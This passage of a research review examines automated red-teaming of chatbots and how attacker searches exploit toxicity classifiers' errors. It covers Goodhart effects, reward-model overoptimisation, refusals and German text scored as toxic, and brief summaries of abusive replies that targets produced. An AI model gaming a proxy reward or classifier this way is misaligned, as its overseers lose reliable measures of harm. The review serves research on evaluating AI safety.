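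Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, observed this effect while making a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. They removed high-scoring documents from its training text, used a second classifier to reject some of its outputs, and steered its word choice during generation, separately and in combination. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Among continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75, the share that people found toxic fell as the treatment got stronger. After the strongest treatments, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives.

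The falling base rate may not explain all of this. The second classifier had already rejected much of the text that both classifiers would flag, so the remaining text with high Perspective scores was disproportionately text on which the two disagreed. The same could happen when developers use one toxicity classifier to make a chatbot safe and a red team uses another to attack it.

### Picking the highest score

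A search can make hits more reliable by finding prompts that draw out more harmful replies, but a higher false-positive rate can cancel most of that gain. If an attacker finds prompts that raise the harmful share of replies from 1% to 10%, the harmful share of hits rises from 31% to 83%, provided the classifier still flags only 2% of the harmless replies. If the same prompts raise that false-positive rate to 20%, only 33% of the hits are harmful. An attacker that learns from the score is rewarded for false positives as well as harmful replies, so nothing in its objective keeps the false-positive rate low.

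Suppose that a reply's score is its harm plus the classifier's error, and that harm and error vary independently, each following a bell curve centred on zero. In best-of-n sampling, the simplest kind of search, the target writes *n* replies and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. The table gives the average harm and error of the winning reply, in units of the error's typical size (its standard deviation).

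| Replies compared | Harm, if it varies as much as the error | Error | Harm, if it varies half as much | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The classifier's errors average zero over all the replies, so it isn't biased towards high scores. The winner's error is large because replies that the classifier overrates are more likely to win. A safe target resembles the right-hand half of the table because its replies differ little in harmfulness, and most of the variation in score comes from the classifier's errors. If people start to call a reply harmful at 2 on this scale, the average winner among 1,000 replies is far below that threshold in actual harmfulness, even though it scores 3.6.

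With *h* for harm, *z* for error and *s* = *h* + *z* for the score, the general rule for these bell curves is

E[*h* | *s*] = *s* · Var(*h*) / (Var(*h*) + Var(*z*)).

The left side is the average harm of replies with score *s*, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is ½ in the left half of the table and ⅕ in the right half.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reformulated and Marilyn Strathern popularised in the 1990s. The effect is fairly mild in the bell-curve example, where the highest-scoring reply is less harmful than its score suggests, but comparing more replies still finds more harm.

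The outcome can be worse if the errors are occasionally enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful, and prove that the difference depends on how often extreme errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse the case where a researcher keeps only texts that score above a very high cutoff. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the cutoff far enough leaves texts that are no better, on average, than unselected ones, because a huge score most likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary text. If the error's tail is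 light enough and the true value has no upper limit, raising the cutoff keeps increasing the average true value of the texts that remain.

A KL penalty doesn't always prevent a model from exploiting the classifier's errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to its starting point, because it needs to produce extremely high-scoring text only very rarely. This can't happen if the reward is a score between 0 and 1, but the reward −log(1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues used, removes that protection because it grows without limit as *s* approaches 1. However, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both appeared to have light tails. They did not test toxicity classifiers, and they doubt that error and true value are independent in practice, so their proof shows only that this failure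 is possible.

### Leaving the text the classifier knows

The search described so far picks among the target's usual replies, on which the classifier makes its usual errors. A stronger search can also reach text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, where the score may no longer be related to harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the first problem, in which the highest-scoring replies are overrated, regressional Goodhart, and the second extremal Goodhart. It compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

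If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, a model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a search will then find answers far longer than anyone wants. Similarly, a toxicity classifier trained on millions of comments may have learned that certain words go with abuse. Its training didn't teach it what a string of six unrelated tokens means, but it still returns a score. Welbl and colleagues point out that scoring a language model's output is already outside Perspective API's intended use, even before an attacker pushes that output further from what the classifier was built to score.

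Regressional error is easier to handle. A researcher who knows roughly how large the errors are can discount high scores accordingly, and the highest-scoring replies are still the best place to look for harm. Once the search moves beyond text like the classifier's training data, no fixed discount works, because the highest-scoring replies may be the least harmful.

### The rise and fall of true reward

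To find out how far a search can go before it does damage, a researcher has to measure the true goal at every stage, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of the people. They studied the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, which predict which of two replies a person would prefer. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and recorded the gold model's score throughout.

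The proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. These curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the average gain in gold score over the initial language model. The distance *d* is the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the optimised model and π₀ the initial one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of 1,000 replies gives a divergence of 5.9 and a *d* of 2.4. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data. Roughly, α sets how fast true reward rises at first and β how strongly the decline sets in, and each method and proxy has its own values. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty in the search objectives.)

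The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the peak is at *d* = 2, or about 150 replies, and true reward returns to its starting value at about 24 million replies. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000. They are less sure of the other formula near *d* = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

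They interpret the two constants as measuring the two kinds of Goodhart effect. If the only problem were that the proxy overrates the outputs it selects, with errors like those in the bell-curve example, true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but never fall. They therefore attribute the shortfall in the initial slope to regressional error and most of the later decline to text outside the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had smaller β, and more training data led to higher gold scores.

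Some red-teaming searches rely on a KL penalty, which in Gao and colleagues' experiments worked like stopping early. The penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no better than without it. They caution that this could depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so researchers can't use KL divergence to judge which of two different searches has optimised harder.

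Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model, and measured quality using GPT-4's judgements. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted, but so did a quadratic in *d*, the form Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports a theoretical result that over-optimisation occurs in best-of-n when *n* is large and the reward model's error stays fixed.

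Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows like

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *K* the KL divergence the search may use. The limit from *M* has a simple source. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* replies, so it can't help anyone choose among more than that, and the best of many bell-curve draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. In the pure form of this law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40%.

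They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192. The predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, although a simple log *M* curve fit almost as well for their smallest proxy. They did not refit Gao and colleagues' curves, train a policy by reinforcement learning or collect human labels.

In red teaming, the toxicity classifier is the proxy, people's judgement of harm is the gold score, and the attacker is the model that drifts. None of these experiments used a toxicity classifier, and in most of them one model stood in for human judgement, so they don't show where the peak lies for Perspective API or Detoxify. Perspective API was trained on 38 million records, far more than any of the proxies in these experiments. But Aouad and colleagues' logarithm suggests that a large training set gives only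 modest protection, and those records are comments, not chatbot replies.

### Errors a search can find

Researchers have documented several kinds of error in toxicity classifiers that a search could exploit. In many training sets, words for minority groups appear mostly in abuse, so classifiers learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found that 30.2% of one heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5 mentioned the word "gay". This figure isn't an error rate, but such terms appeared disproportionately often in the false positives they read. The *Lost in Moderation* audit tested a different service, Google's text moderation, on 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless. The service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless statements.

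Dialect can have a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues prompted their unfiltered model with tweets in African-American English and in what they call White-aligned English, and generated 25 continuations of each. The classifier scored at least one continuation above 0.5 for 72% of the African-American English tweets, against 59% of the others. Human raters gave the two groups almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. They rated only 100 samples per group, and an average isn't directly comparable with the highest of 25 scores. Even so, an attacker rewarded by the classifier could increase its reward by writing in African-American English.

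There is less evidence about swearing without insult. Detoxify's documentation includes a warning about it but no error rate. Welbl and colleagues noticed a related fault caused by the standard test, which cuts continuations off after 20 tokens. If the cut falls inside an innocent word, the remaining letters can spell a rude one and set off the classifier. Their overall results were similar when they used longer samples and removed unfinished sentences.

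Classifiers also have trouble with text that quotes harmful language in order to reject it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected hateful statements and expert-written rebuttals to them. The table gives the share of each that four systems labelled hateful.

| System | Rebuttals wrongly flagged | Hateful statements flagged |
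|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 20.0% | 63.3% |
| A RoBERTa hate-speech classifier | 17.8% | 73.3% |
| ToxiGen classifier | 24.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 80.0% |

Most of these figures have wide margins of error, between 5 and 10 percentage points, but the ToxiGen classifier flagged the rebuttals about as often as the hatred. This is a serious weakness for red teaming because a safety-trained chatbot often repeats part of a request when it refuses it. For example, "I won't write a post claiming that immigrants are criminals" contains most of the words of the post it refuses to write. Gligorić and colleagues tested rebuttals, not refusals, but a classifier that confuses quoting an insult with making one could easily fail on both.

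Missing context causes errors, but supplying it can cause others, because a classifier that also sees the prompt may flag the target's reply for the attacker's words. In the gradient search, the figure fell from 33% to 12% when the independent classifier no longer saw the prompts. That drop is a rough upper limit on the errors caused by seeing the prompt, since some of the replies the classifier stopped flagging may have been harmful as answers to their prompts.

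The language of a text can also move its score. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) ran Perspective API on German tweets about vaccines and on machine translations of them into English. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English, and on average a moderator using a fixed threshold would have removed about four times as many tweets in German. Translating Italian tweets with the same software barely changed their scores, so softening in translation probably doesn't explain the gap. The German scores also clustered on a few exact values, which suggests a fault in the model. In another sample of tweets, those values accounted for more than 10% of the scores. The measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw may have corrected the fault since. An attacker that got a chatbot to answer in German would have raised the typical score without making the replies ruder.

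People can also deliberately disguise abuse so that a classifier misses it, which produces false negatives instead of false positives.

### Where exploitation should be rare and where common

Whether a search ends up with harm or with errors depends partly on how common the prompts that lead to each are in the starting model. Under the objective with a KL penalty, the best attacker writes each prompt with probability proportional to π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β), where π₀(*x*) is the prompt's probability under the starting model, *r*(*x*) is its average reward, and β is again the weight of the penalty. Suppose prompts that draw false positives are 50 times as common in the starting model as prompts that draw real abuse. If both kinds earn the same reward, they remain 50 times as common after training. For the two kinds to become equally common, the prompts that draw real abuse must earn β · log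 50 more on average, which is 0.39 when β is 0.1 and 0.08 when β is 0.02.

Strong optimisation therefore doesn't always favour errors. With a small β, the search would favour real abuse if it reliably scored even slightly higher than the errors. Against a safety-trained target, it often won't. A prompt that draws vicious abuse once in 20 attempts has a low average score, whereas a prompt that makes the target repeat an identity term or quote an insult while refusing may trigger the classifier every time. Strong optimisation also pushes the search towards unfamiliar text, where the classifier's errors may be larger than any score for real abuse.

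Exploitation should then be rare when the target is a base language model that readily produces toxic text and the search is weak, as in few-shot prompting or choosing the best of a handful of replies. The search can get high scores from real abuse, so there is little need to exploit the classifier's errors. Exploitation should be common when a strong search attacks a safety-trained target, especially if the search can write unnatural text.

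The mixed cases are harder to predict. A weak search against a safe target should return few hits, most of them false positives explained by the base rate alone. A strong search against a base model may keep finding real abuse for a long time, but the share of confirmed hits should fall if the search continues after abuse stops being the easiest way to raise the score. If people confirmed just as large a share of hits against a safety-trained target after a long search as after a short one, that would count against the selection argument, or at least show that the classifier had fewer usable errors than its record suggests.

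## What exploited searches return

The clearest published case of classifier exploitation is in an appendix by Lee and colleagues, who changed the classifier in their GFlowNet search to see the effect. The target was Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacker was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they first fine-tuned on 3,003 harmful requests from two public collections. The main experiments on this target used Llama Guard for the score, while the appendix used the hate-speech classifier by Vidgen and colleagues.

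The attacker learned to write requests for violence, and the target refused them. Lee and colleagues give four examples, with both classifiers' scores for each refusal.

| Request | Hate-speech classifier | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to exterminate a group | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Ways to poison a group | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| How to torture a member of a group | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| A video with the reader's favourite Nazis | 0.72 | 0.01 |

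The refusals score high because they repeat the requests. In the first example, the target declines to give advice on "harming or exterminating any living being" and then names the group, so the sentence combines a violent verb with a group's name, as a threat would. The group names in the first three requests look invented, so the classifier seems to react to the form of the sentence rather than to any group in its training data. If the classifier scored the request along with the refusal, as Lee and colleagues' definition of the score implies, part of the attacker's reward came from its own words.

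Refusals do particularly well in this search. The toxicity part of the reward is the score raised to the power 1/β, and β was 0.1, so a score of 0.96 gives 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.66. Llama Guard's score of 0.02 for the same refusal would give about 10⁻¹⁷. The reward also favours prompts whose responses score highly every time, and a violent request gets much the same refusal each time. All four scores also exceed 0.7, the threshold for a prompt to enter the second stage's training data.

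Lee and colleagues report the same fault in two other attackers trained with this classifier as the reward, one using ordinary reinforcement learning and the other using the curiosity-driven method, so the fault doesn't depend on the GFlowNet. It occurred with both Llama 2 and Gemma-2b-it, a small chatbot from Google. They give four examples of false positives but don't report how often they occurred.

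When Llama Guard was the reward, about 63% of the trained attacker's prompts drew replies that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. In the printed examples of these replies, the target complied, but some of the content is mild. One reply explains how to grow cannabis in a garden (0.96). Another lists the benefits of making fake jackets for Australian shops that sell alcohol (0.85), which is more nonsensical than criminal. Because Llama Guard was both the reward and the judge, the 63% could include replies that it misclassified.

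### Cats, dogs and 196 prompts

Hong and colleagues had already attacked the same chatbot with their curiosity-driven search. They scored the replies with the ToxiGen classifier because Meta had used it to evaluate Llama 2 and had reported that 0% of the chatbot's replies to the ToxiGen prompts were toxic. The search found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier called toxic.

The paper includes 14 different replies from this experiment. The highest-scoring reply (0.99) was that cats can't be friends with humans because cats are not sentient. Others were that dogs and cats can't live in the same house (0.91), that a child can't do anything for a parent (0.86) and that college football is not a real activity (0.51). These claims are false and rather silly, but they insult nobody. The closest to an insult is a reply that a Chinese cook has no personal life or experiences (0.88). Quoted alone,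 it could pass for a slur on a group, but the reply was an objection to a muddled question.

The replies probably have their odd form because of the target's instructions. In a standard opening message, Hong and colleagues asked the target to be respectful and safe, and to explain itself when a question makes no sense or "is not factually coherent". Ten of the 14 replies contain an objection in almost those words. The attacker, a small GPT-2 imitating lists of ordinary questions, produced many muddled ones.

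The ToxiGen classifier's training data may explain the scores. Its toxic examples contain almost no slurs, so the classifier had to learn subtler signs of contempt. One plausible sign is a claim that some class of beings lacks intelligence or feeling, as in the sentence about cats, which would be vicious if it were about a minority group.

Hong and colleagues argue that the result shows curiosity-driven search can find toxic replies that fixed test sets miss, and that Llama 2's training on human preferences was not enough to make it safe. Their argument has some merit because they used the same classifier as Meta. If Meta's 0% counts as evidence that the model is safe, the 196 hits should count as evidence that it is not.

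The printed replies fit better with another explanation, that most or all of the 196 hits are false positives. The 182 unprinted replies could be worse, but researchers usually print their strongest examples. The same appendix also prints sexually explicit and racist replies from another model, so these examples weren't chosen to avoid offensive text. False positives could also explain the number of hits. Hong and colleagues' other searches with these settings generated 40,000 prompts each. If this one did too, its hit rate was about 0.5%, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would produce about 200 hits from a target that never wrote anything toxic.

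### Sixteen people and no hits

Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people, drawn from the authors and their colleagues, to try to provoke the same chatbot for five minutes each. Across 100 attempts in total, no reply scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues found this surprising, since people already know what toxic text is, and took it as a sign that automated red-teaming finds effective prompts that people miss.

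If the 196 hits are false positives, the search was better than people at triggering the classifier's errors, and the pilot study can't show whether it was better at finding harm. The participants were trying to get toxic replies, but the classifier flagged none of the chatbot's replies as toxic. Someone trying to provoke a chatbot is unlikely to ask whether their cat is a good friend, so the participants had little chance of stumbling on this classifier's errors.

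The study is also too small to support the comparison between people and the search. If people had the same 0.5% hit rate as the search, 100 attempts would still produce no hits about 61% of the time.

The participants probably met many refusals, which suggests that the ToxiGen classifier doesn't usually mistake this chatbot's refusals for abuse. The hate-speech classifier gave similar refusals scores of up to 0.96. The two searches thus returned different kinds of harmless text: refusals that name violent acts, and solemn remarks about the limits of cats. Both searches targeted the same chatbot, so the difference probably comes mainly from the classifiers and partly from the attackers' different starting prompts.

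### The curiosity method with another judge

When Lee and colleagues ran the curiosity-driven method against Llama 2, with Llama Guard as both reward and judge, it found no successful attacks. None of the 10,000 prompts they sampled from the trained attacker scored above 0.2, and training produced no prompts good enough to keep for the second stage of their own method.

The two experiments differ in more than the classifier. Hong and colleagues counted every prompt the attacker wrote during training. Their attacker started out imitating everyday questions, whereas Lee and colleagues' attacker already wrote harmful requests. The classifiers also detect different things, so a demeaning remark could count as a hit for one and not the other. Lee and colleagues ran a competitor's method as a baseline, which researchers have less reason to tune carefully than their own.

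Lee and colleagues' own search collected 9,021 prompts that met its standards on the same target with the same judge, so the failed run doesn't show that Llama 2 was impossible to attack. The run more likely failed because harmful replies were so rare at the start that the curiosity-driven attacker had almost no reward to learn from. The ToxiGen classifier's false positives would have provided a reward, but the attacker would have learned to ask about cats. Having people or Llama Guard rate the original 196 replies would be a direct test.

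### Training a model to score low

A similar problem appears when developers instead train a language model to produce text that scores low. Welbl and colleagues combined their three treatments and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective API. The rate fell from 87% to 8% with toxic openings, from 44% to 1% with harmless openings, and from 16% to zero with no opening.

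Human raters confirmed that the treatments made the models less toxic overall. For the untreated model, a larger share of raters also called a text toxic when its Perspective score was higher. Careless rating is unlikely to explain why false positives dominated the top scores after the strongest treatments, because the raters' agreement was similar for the untreated model (0.49) and across all the models (0.48), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

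Heavy filtering of the training data did not close the gap between dialects in Perspective API's scores. The API still flagged at least one continuation for 22% of tweets in African-American English, compared with 14% in White-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicities of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. A red team that relied on the classifier would report a weakness with African-American English that the raters didn't find.

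Welbl and colleagues doubted whether lowering the toxicity scores further would make the models seem any less toxic to people. It would also make the models worse at predicting text. The most heavily filtered model predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size, and its predictions worsened most on text by or about marginalised groups.

### Targets that do produce abuse

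The hate-speech classifier that rewarded refusals from Llama 2 worked much better on targets with little or no safety training. Lee and colleagues used it as the reward against GPT-2 and against Dolly-v2-7b, an open model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid toxic replies. All 12 high-scoring replies they print from these two targets either endorse an insult to a group or describe hurting someone. GPT-2's output included agreement that a nationality was inferior and suggestions of tools for attacking a Black person. Dolly's included a stated wish to kill Jews and an argument that gay men make unsuitable parents.

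This comes close to a controlled experiment, because both cases used the same classifier and search method and differed mainly in the target. The search found abuse when the target readily produced it, and refusals when the target refused. The authors chose the examples, so the examples can't show what share of all the hits was real, but none of them resembles the remarks about cats.

Hong and colleagues' hits on Dolly are more mixed. They include racist claims about Black people's bodies and a description of a sex act on an unconscious woman, but also a plain statement of the anatomical difference between men and women, which scored above 0.5 like the rest. GPT-4's judgments matched more than half of the classifier's flags on a sample of Dolly replies. When a target produces plenty of real abuse, false positives still occur but make up a smaller share of what the search finds.

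### Second opinions on the gradient search

Wichers and colleagues used other classifiers to rescore the results of every attacker they tried. The independent classifier was four times the size of the one used in training and was trained on crowd workers' safety ratings. The table gives the percentage of prompts that were unique and drew an unsafe reply, meaning a score above 0.9 for the safety classifiers and above 0.5 for Perspective API.

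| Source of the prompts | Training classifier, prompt and reply | Independent classifier, prompt and reply | Independent classifier, reply only | Perspective API, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient search | 71% | 33% | 12% | 14% |
| With a term for fluent wording | 94% | 86% | 62% | 61% |
| With the prompt hidden from the classifier | 24% | 42% | 57% | 21% |
| Language model trained by gradient | 22% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
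| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| People (Bot-Adversarial Dialogue) | 1% | 3% | 4% | 8% |

The basic search depends most on its training classifier. Some of its hits contain no words. In one, the reply was a fragment of web-page code, which the training classifier labeled unsafe and the independent classifier labeled safe.

The version with a term for fluent wording gave far better results, although it optimised the same classifier and scored even higher on it. Its prompts were somewhat more natural and much more varied, but two of the co-authors rated them only 2.29 out of 5 for coherence and 4.13 for toxicity, so this search mostly succeeded with offensive prompts in broken English. The co-authors rated 50 prompts from each method but none of the replies, so the evidence that the replies were harmful comes entirely from classifiers.

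The version that hid the prompt had a higher success rate when scored by the independent classifier than by its own, but Perspective API flagged far fewer of these hits. Two-thirds of the replies were in German, and many mentioned political movements or leaders. The safety classifiers label opinions about political parties unsafe, while Perspective API scores rudeness, so part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of harm.

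The German replies are also a sign of exploitation. Wichers and colleagues had trained their safety classifiers mainly on English, and they suspected that the one used in the search sometimes labeled harmless German text unsafe. The language model they trained by gradient ended up writing only German prompts. Its success rate was 24% when the independent classifier scored the original replies and 19% when it scored English translations. For the search with the fluency term, removing German words from the vocabulary raised the success rate from 44% to 62%, presumably because the search could no longer rely on German text to exploit the classifier.

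Wichers and colleagues also attacked a version of the target that they had trained to give safer replies. Reinforcement learning found almost nothing, but the basic gradient search still succeeded with 18% of its prompts when the independent classifier saw both prompt and reply, and with 20% when it saw only the reply. These results seem to be good evidence of real faults in the safer model, though some of the 20% may be punctuation whose harm is debatable. The search sometimes got the model to write triple parentheses, an antisemitic marker that the independent classifier doesn't recognise. The team counted these as unsafe by a separate rule, even when the reply merely closed parentheses that the prompt had opened.

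### EvoTox and its expert raters

The best evidence that a search can find real toxicity in chatbots trained to avoid harmful replies comes from *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), in which Corbo, Bancale and colleagues introduced EvoTox. They tested four such chatbots, with 7 to 671 billion parameters. Each run started with a question from a public set of harmful requests. In each of up to ten rounds, a second language model rewrote the current question in five ways, each meant to draw out a different kind of reply, such as an insulting or a sexist one. The score was the highest of six Perspective API ratings, including those for insults, threats and profanity.

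Over 100 runs for each pairing of chatbot and rewriting model, EvoTox's best score was higher than every baseline's more than nine times in ten. The baselines included random questions, collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's refusals). But in preliminary runs, EvoTox's scores levelled off at an average of about 0.35, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so a typical run didn't end in a hit.

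Corbo and colleagues then had psychologists and psychotherapists rate the replies. The experts found EvoTox's replies significantly more toxic than those from the baselines, so people also noticed the increase that the search produced. This comparison between methods doesn't show what share of the replies the experts would call harmful, or how many of the highest-scoring ones were false positives.

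AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts automatically, got the fewest refusals of any method, but the replies it drew scored much lower on Perspective API than EvoTox's, probably because Perspective API gives low scores to polite help with a crime. EvoTox's higher scores therefore mean that it was better at drawing out rude or hostile language, not at getting the chatbots to help with wrongdoing.

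### Comparison with the base-rate predictions

Most of these results fit the predictions for permissive and safety-trained targets.

| Experiment | Target | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, hate-speech classifier | GPT-2 and Dolly | Mostly real | All 12 printed high-scoring replies are abusive or violent |
| Lee and colleagues, hate-speech classifier | Llama 2 | Mostly false | All four printed hits are refusals |
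| Hong and colleagues | Llama 2 | Mostly false | At most one of the 14 printed replies could pass for an insult |
| Welbl and colleagues | Models after the strongest treatments | Mostly false | Raters found most texts scoring above 0.75 harmless |
| Wichers and colleagues, basic search | Model without extra safety training | Real at first, then false | Success fell from 71% to 12% when judged on the reply alone |
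| Wichers and colleagues, fluency term | Model without extra safety training | Real at first, then false | Success fell from 94% to 62% when judged on the reply alone |
| Corbo and colleagues | Safety-trained chatbots | Few hits, mostly false | Scores averaged about 0.35, but experts rated the replies as more toxic than the baselines' |

The base rate alone could account for Hong and colleagues' 196 hits, so their search may not have exploited the classifier at all. The base rate does not explain Lee and colleagues' refusals as easily. Lee and colleagues report that the classifier's errors led the trained attacker to produce false positives. Their printed examples all rely on the same error, which is what selection by the score should produce.

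The base rate can't explain the difference between the two gradient searches. Both attacked the same model with the same classifier, and the one that scored higher on that classifier also had far more of its hits confirmed. Strong optimisation seems to produce a smaller share of false hits when the search has to write text closer to ordinary language. EvoTox's results also fit this explanation, since its rewriting model produced fluent questions and had only 50 attempts per run.

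None of these experiments tracked how the share of confirmed hits changed during a search. This would distinguish the two explanations, because false positives should become more common as the attacker learns if they come from exploitation, but stay equally common if they come from the base rate.

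## Checking whether the hits are harmful

Much of the evidence that searches exploit classifiers comes from the few replies that researchers chose to print. A researcher who has all of a search's hits can check them more thoroughly. The easiest check is to read a random sample. Rescoring the hits with a held-out judge takes a little more work, and having people label a sample blind takes more still. The most laborious check is to repeat the blind labelling on hits from prompts that no search optimised.

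### Reading a random sample

Reading 20 hits takes a few minutes and can reveal a recurring classifier error, such as flagging refusals that repeat the request. If 10% of the hits are false positives, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one. Finding none is only weak evidence that false positives are rare, because a sample of 20 would contain none about one time in 20 even if 14% of the hits were false positives.

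The sample of hits has to be random because the highest-scoring ones may be the clearest abuse or the classifier's worst errors, and neither represents the rest. If the attacker has collapsed into repeating one attack, most of the sample will be the same reply. Those repeats should stay in when estimating the share of outputs that are harmful, but a researcher who wants to count separate faults should remove near-duplicates first.

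Reading the hits can't give a trustworthy estimate of what share are harmful, because the reader knows that every reply is a hit. The reader is also often the person who built the search and wants it to have worked.

### Rescoring with another classifier

Hong and colleagues checked whether their attacker had merely learned to satisfy one classifier. They compared the hate-speech classifier's scores for replies from Dolly, the target without safety training, with those of two other classifiers, and found a correlation of 0.95 with Detoxify and 0.92 with the ToxiGen classifier. They concluded that the attacker had not overfitted to a single classifier.

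The correlations are evidence against one kind of exploitation, in which the search finds odd strings that only the hate-speech classifier scores as toxic. If many of the high-scoring replies had been like this, the other two classifiers would have scored them low and the correlations would have been weaker. But classifiers can also agree because they make the same mistakes, such as treating words for minority groups as a sign of abuse. The hate-speech and ToxiGen classifiers are both versions of RoBERTa, so they may share biases from before either was trained on toxicity labels.

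A small model shows how little a correlation says about shared errors. Let each classifier's score be *h* + *c* + *e*, where *h* is the reply's harm, *c* is an error that both classifiers make and *e* is an error that only one makes. If these parts vary independently and *e* varies equally in both classifiers, the correlation between their scores is

(Var(*h*) + Var(*c*)) / (Var(*h*) + Var(*c*) + Var(*e*)).

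If two classifiers' scores have a correlation of 0.95, harm and shared error together make up 95% of the variance, but the correlation does not determine the share of each. If harm makes up the full 95%, each classifier's score has a correlation of 0.97 with harm. If harm makes up 50% and shared error 45%, the correlation with harm is only 0.71.

Shared errors matter even more when a researcher counts replies that two classifiers both flag. In the earlier example, a classifier flags 90 of 100 harmful replies and 198 of 9,900 harmless ones. A second classifier with the same error rates, making its errors independently, would flag 81 of those 90 harmful replies and about 4 of those 198 harmless ones, so 95% of the replies flagged by both would be harmful. If the second classifier still flagged the 81 harmful replies but repeated half of the first one's false positives, or 99 replies, only 45%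 of the replies flagged by both would be harmful.

Using Dolly as the target probably also raised the correlations. Dolly produces both plain abuse and ordinary answers, which most classifiers can tell apart, and these easy cases can dominate a correlation computed over all replies. Agreement among the hits alone could be much lower. The ToxiGen classifier also appears to be the one that gave Llama 2's remark about cats a score of 0.99, so its agreement is only limited evidence that the hits are harmful.

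A low score from the second classifier is more informative than a high one, because it means at least one of the two classifiers is wrong if they use the same definition of harm. If their definitions differ, as with a safety classifier and Perspective API, both could be right, so someone still has to read the replies.

### GPT-4's verdicts on the same replies

For each method they had compared, Hong and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label 3,000 of Dolly's replies as toxic or not. Their figure shows the share of replies given each label.

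| | Classifier: not toxic | Classifier: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

According to these labels, the classifier called 44.5% of the replies toxic, and GPT-4 agreed on 23.6% of all replies, which is only 53% of the classifier's hits. The 53% is calculated from the figure and does not appear in the paper. The paper instead reports a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 score (a kind of average of the two) of 0.81, and describes them as near one.

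Precision for toxic replies is the share of the classifier's hits that GPT-4 confirms, which should be 0.53. The paper instead prints a precision of 0.71 (52.0 divided by 72.9) and a recall of 0.94 (52.0 divided by 55.6), which describe the non-toxic replies. Even for those replies, the labels on the figure would make the precision 0.94 and the recall 0.71. The paper swapped either precision and recall or the labels on the figure's axes.

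If the axis labels are wrong, the classifier called only 27.2% of the replies toxic, and GPT-4 confirmed 87% of those hits. The figure alone can't show whether the labels are wrong, but GPT-4's instructions, which were to call a text toxic if it could make anyone uncomfortable, give this reading some support. With such a broad definition, GPT-4 should flag more replies than a hate-speech classifier, not fewer.

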